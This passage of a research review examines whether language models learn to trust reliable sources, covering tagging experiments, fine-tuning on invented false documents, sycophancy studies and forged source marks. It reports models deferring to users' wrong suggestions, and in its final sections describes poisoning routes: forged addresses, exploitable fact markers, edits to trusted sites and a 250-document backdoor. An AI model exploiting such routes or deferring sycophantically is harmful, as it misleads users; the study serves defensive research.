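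The reason training has this effect is less clear. Small-batch training is known to favour parameters at which different examples have similar gradients, and the effect of the tags did weaken as batches grew. But the model also learned less overall with large batches, so this evidence is not conclusive.

Alternatively, the model may store the two kinds of definition differently and learn to retrieve only one kind. A simple classifier could not find a record of the tag in the model's internal activity while the model answered questions, so the model probably does not look up the tag before answering. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) proposes instead that the model infers that a source is reliable because this would explain the other text it has seen.

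On any of these accounts, the model learns which sources to trust by comparing them with the rest of the training data. This has the same weakness as comparing the ten suppliers with one another. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could gain credibility this way, because so much other text appears to support them.

### Marking useful text

Two later studies marked sources from the start of training and measured how much the models learned. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of information each model stored. When trained only on these biographies, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters could store at least 1 bit per parameter after training on each fact 100 times.

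They then added seven times as much junk text, and the amount of useful information the model stored fell by a factor of up to 20. When they put a special token in front of every useful biography, it fell by a factor of only 2. With the special token and 300 repetitions of each fact, the loss disappeared.

Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, and conclude that models can learn which sites are rich in knowledge without being told. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the junk was no less true than the useful text and was only repeated too rarely to learn. It consisted of biographies of 100 million other invented people, most of whom never appeared during training. When the junk repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, it did no harm. A website that repeated the same falsehoods a hundred times would resemble the useful data in this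 experiment, so the token might help a model learn those falsehoods too.

### Training with web addresses

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained language models on documents labelled with real web addresses. For the first 90% of training, each document began with its website's domain name, which the model saw but did not have to predict. The last 10% used documents without addresses, so that the model would also work without them.

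Training with the addresses improved the average score at every model size tested (600 million, 1.6 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters). After training on 160 billion tokens, the 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests with addresses and 55.7% without them. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so training with addresses needed a third less data. Each result comes from a single run, but the gain also appeared with three different collections of web text.

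This is a gain in efficiency, and two variations suggest that it has little to do with trust:

| What stood before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.7% |
| Domain name | 56.7% |
| Random string for each domain | 56.7% |
| Topic of the document, written by another model | 56.6% |

The results with random strings show that the model did not need a website's name or reputation. It could still have learned which strings marked reliable documents, as Pythia did with its random tags. But a topic such as "technology leader biography" helped almost as much, even though it does not identify a source. Gao and colleagues conclude that the marks mainly help by grouping similar documents. They leave open whether the model also learns to favour the better groups.

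TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, is the test that comes closest to measuring false beliefs. Training with addresses raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%, but ordinary training on 240 billion tokens reached 37.8%, so most of the improvement could come from faster learning. Neither study ran a direct test, which would involve planting false claims under some addresses and true ones under others, then asking the model about both without an address.

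### Training on text marked as false

A trainer could state in the text which sources are unreliable, so that the model doesn't have to work this out itself. Recent experiments suggest that such statements hardly work.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents that supported a false claim. The model typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents before it answered questions as if the claim were true. When they trained it on conversations instead, adding a warning that the information was false reduced belief in absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had no effect on more plausible ones.

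Before training, Llama rated most of the documents as obviously machine-written, but it still came to believe them. The only approach that kept the model from believing any of the false facts was to train it on conversations in which an instruction told it to pretend that the fact was true. Putting the same instruction before ordinary documents fully worked only for the absurd claims.

In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) tested stronger warnings on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. One set of documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Paragraphs before and after each document stated emphatically that none of it was true. The table shows how often the trained model identified the claims as fictional, for four sets of claims.

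| Claims | No warning | Warning before and after | Penman's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheeran | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| Dentist | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| Novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| Mixed | 7% | 12% | 94% |

The average was about 9% with warnings, no better than the 15% without them. One reason may be that the training loss measures how well the model predicts the document's words. A model that treats Sheeran's win as fact can predict those words as well as one that treats it as fiction, so the loss does little to favor the second interpretation. Penman also suggests that the warning may have too little influence because it is so much shorter than the document.

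Penman's remedy, *Goggles*, changes the gradient instead of the text. During fine-tuning, a small additional network adds a correction to each gradient. Penman trains this network so that a model fine-tuned on a document with these corrections later answers like a model told in its prompt that the document was fiction. Preparing the network takes about 190 hours of computing on high-end chips, but it then works on new documents. Unlike clipping, which only shortens an update, Goggles changes what the model learns. But it does not detect false documents, so the trainer has to decide when to use it.

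The wording of the warning may also matter. In an informal test posted on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan found that plainly stating that a document was false did little to reduce models' belief in it. Attributing the document to a well-known fiction writer, or quoting an expert who denied its claim, reduced belief more. If this holds up, naming a source could work better than labelling its text false, perhaps because named sources are much more common than such labels in ordinary training text.

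These failures are compatible with the success of the random tags, because in the tag experiment the model saw a thousand cases in which other training data contradicted definitions with the unreliable tag. A warning without such evidence is only an instruction, and fine-tuning does not reliably make the model follow instructions. Even with the contradicting data, the tags had a small effect.

### Weighing a source in a prompt

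The same warnings work much better in a prompt. According to Penman, models readily treat a document as fiction when the prompt contains both the document and the warning. Similarly, when Krasheninnikov and colleagues put each definition directly before its question, the model relied on definitions with the reliable tag and ignored those with the unreliable one.

A model can compare a claim, its source and the question at once when all three are in its prompt, and its parameters do not change. Training adjusts the parameters after the model sees the claim, and the question comes later, without the source. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge sources in a prompt, adds that models often don't see several documents together during training. A model that weighs sources well in a prompt may therefore still learn falsehoods from the same sources in training.

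How far a model should trust a source depends on the source's accuracy. Suppose a question has K possible answers, and a source is right with probability p and otherwise equally likely to give any wrong answer. If the source recommends an answer, the odds of that answer against any other should be multiplied by

p(K − 1)/(1 − p)

With four options, this factor is 1 for a source that is right 25% of the time, 3 for one that is right 50% of the time, and 27 for one that is right 90% of the time. If a model gives one answer a probability of 80% and another 10%, it should keep the first when a source that is right 50% of the time recommends the second, but switch when the source is right 90% of the time. A model can therefore be right to follow a recommendation that turns out to be wrong.

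In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They chose questions that each model answered correctly, then added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. The prompt stated how often the claim's source had been right. All four models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose. When a user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, the models that changed their answers usually gave the source's.

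However, some models changed their answers much more easily than others. In a further test, where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. A model that judged sources well would seldom adopt the user's suggestion and would usually adopt the credible source's. Instructions not to defer to the user lowered both rates, so they made the models less likely to change their answers without making them much better at telling sources apart.

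Models differ in how much they adjust to a source's stated accuracy. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma followed a wrong suggestion 1.3% of the time when the source's stated accuracy was 20%, and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%. GPT-5.4's rate changed little across that range, and Qwen3-32B followed accurate and inaccurate sources at similar rates.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) compares models with the odds formula on questions with four options. Under the formula, a source that is right 25% of the time should have no influence, and a suggestion from a source that is never right should count against that option. But the versions of Gemma and Qwen in this test moved substantially towards the suggestion in both cases. They also moved further when the stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%. Their responses evidently depended on the mere presence of a suggestion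 as well as on its source.

All these prompts include the source's accuracy, which a web document usually does not. A model reading a web document has to estimate the source's reliability and then use that estimate, and it may fail at either step. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes Learn2Discern, a benchmark that measures the two failures separately. The paper also points out that one rating per source may be too crude, since a source can be reliable on some subjects and not on others.

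### Forged and missing marks

A model trained only on text with source marks may do badly without them. When Gao and colleagues used addresses throughout training, the model's average score when tested without addresses was 50.3%, over 5 points below that of a model trained the ordinary way. Leaving out the addresses for the last 10% of training solved this problem. But the text in that last portion then carries no source marks, so a trainer who uses this schedule should keep doubtful text out of it.

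Another gap is that models do not seem to automatically distrust a source they have never seen, since the unfamiliar tag did better than the reliable one. Someone whose website has a bad reputation could get around this by moving the same text to a new address.

Marks are also easy to imitate if they are ordinary text. Gao and colleagues improved their model's answers by putting invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com in front of test questions. On one test of common sense, the model was 60.9% accurate with the address of a real trivia site and 53.6% accurate with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model responds to the address whether or not the text came from that site.

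*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) takes this further by training models on many documents, each beginning with a fact inside a special marker. Afterwards, the models treated new false facts inside the marker somewhat like facts they had learned in training. They did so more often when the training had covered more facts. The researchers wanted this effect for safety tests, but in a deployed model, anyone able to type the marker could exploit it.

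A trainer can make marks harder to forge by taking them from the collection software's record of where it found each document, and by removing anything in the document that looks like a mark. These steps don't help when an attacker gets text onto a site the model already treats as reliable, for example by editing an encyclopedia page. The experiment with 95% reliable tags suggests that the model would then be more likely to treat the text as true than if it came from a site with a bad record. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with only 250 documents, so a trusted site that accepts public contributions needs checking as much as an unknown one.
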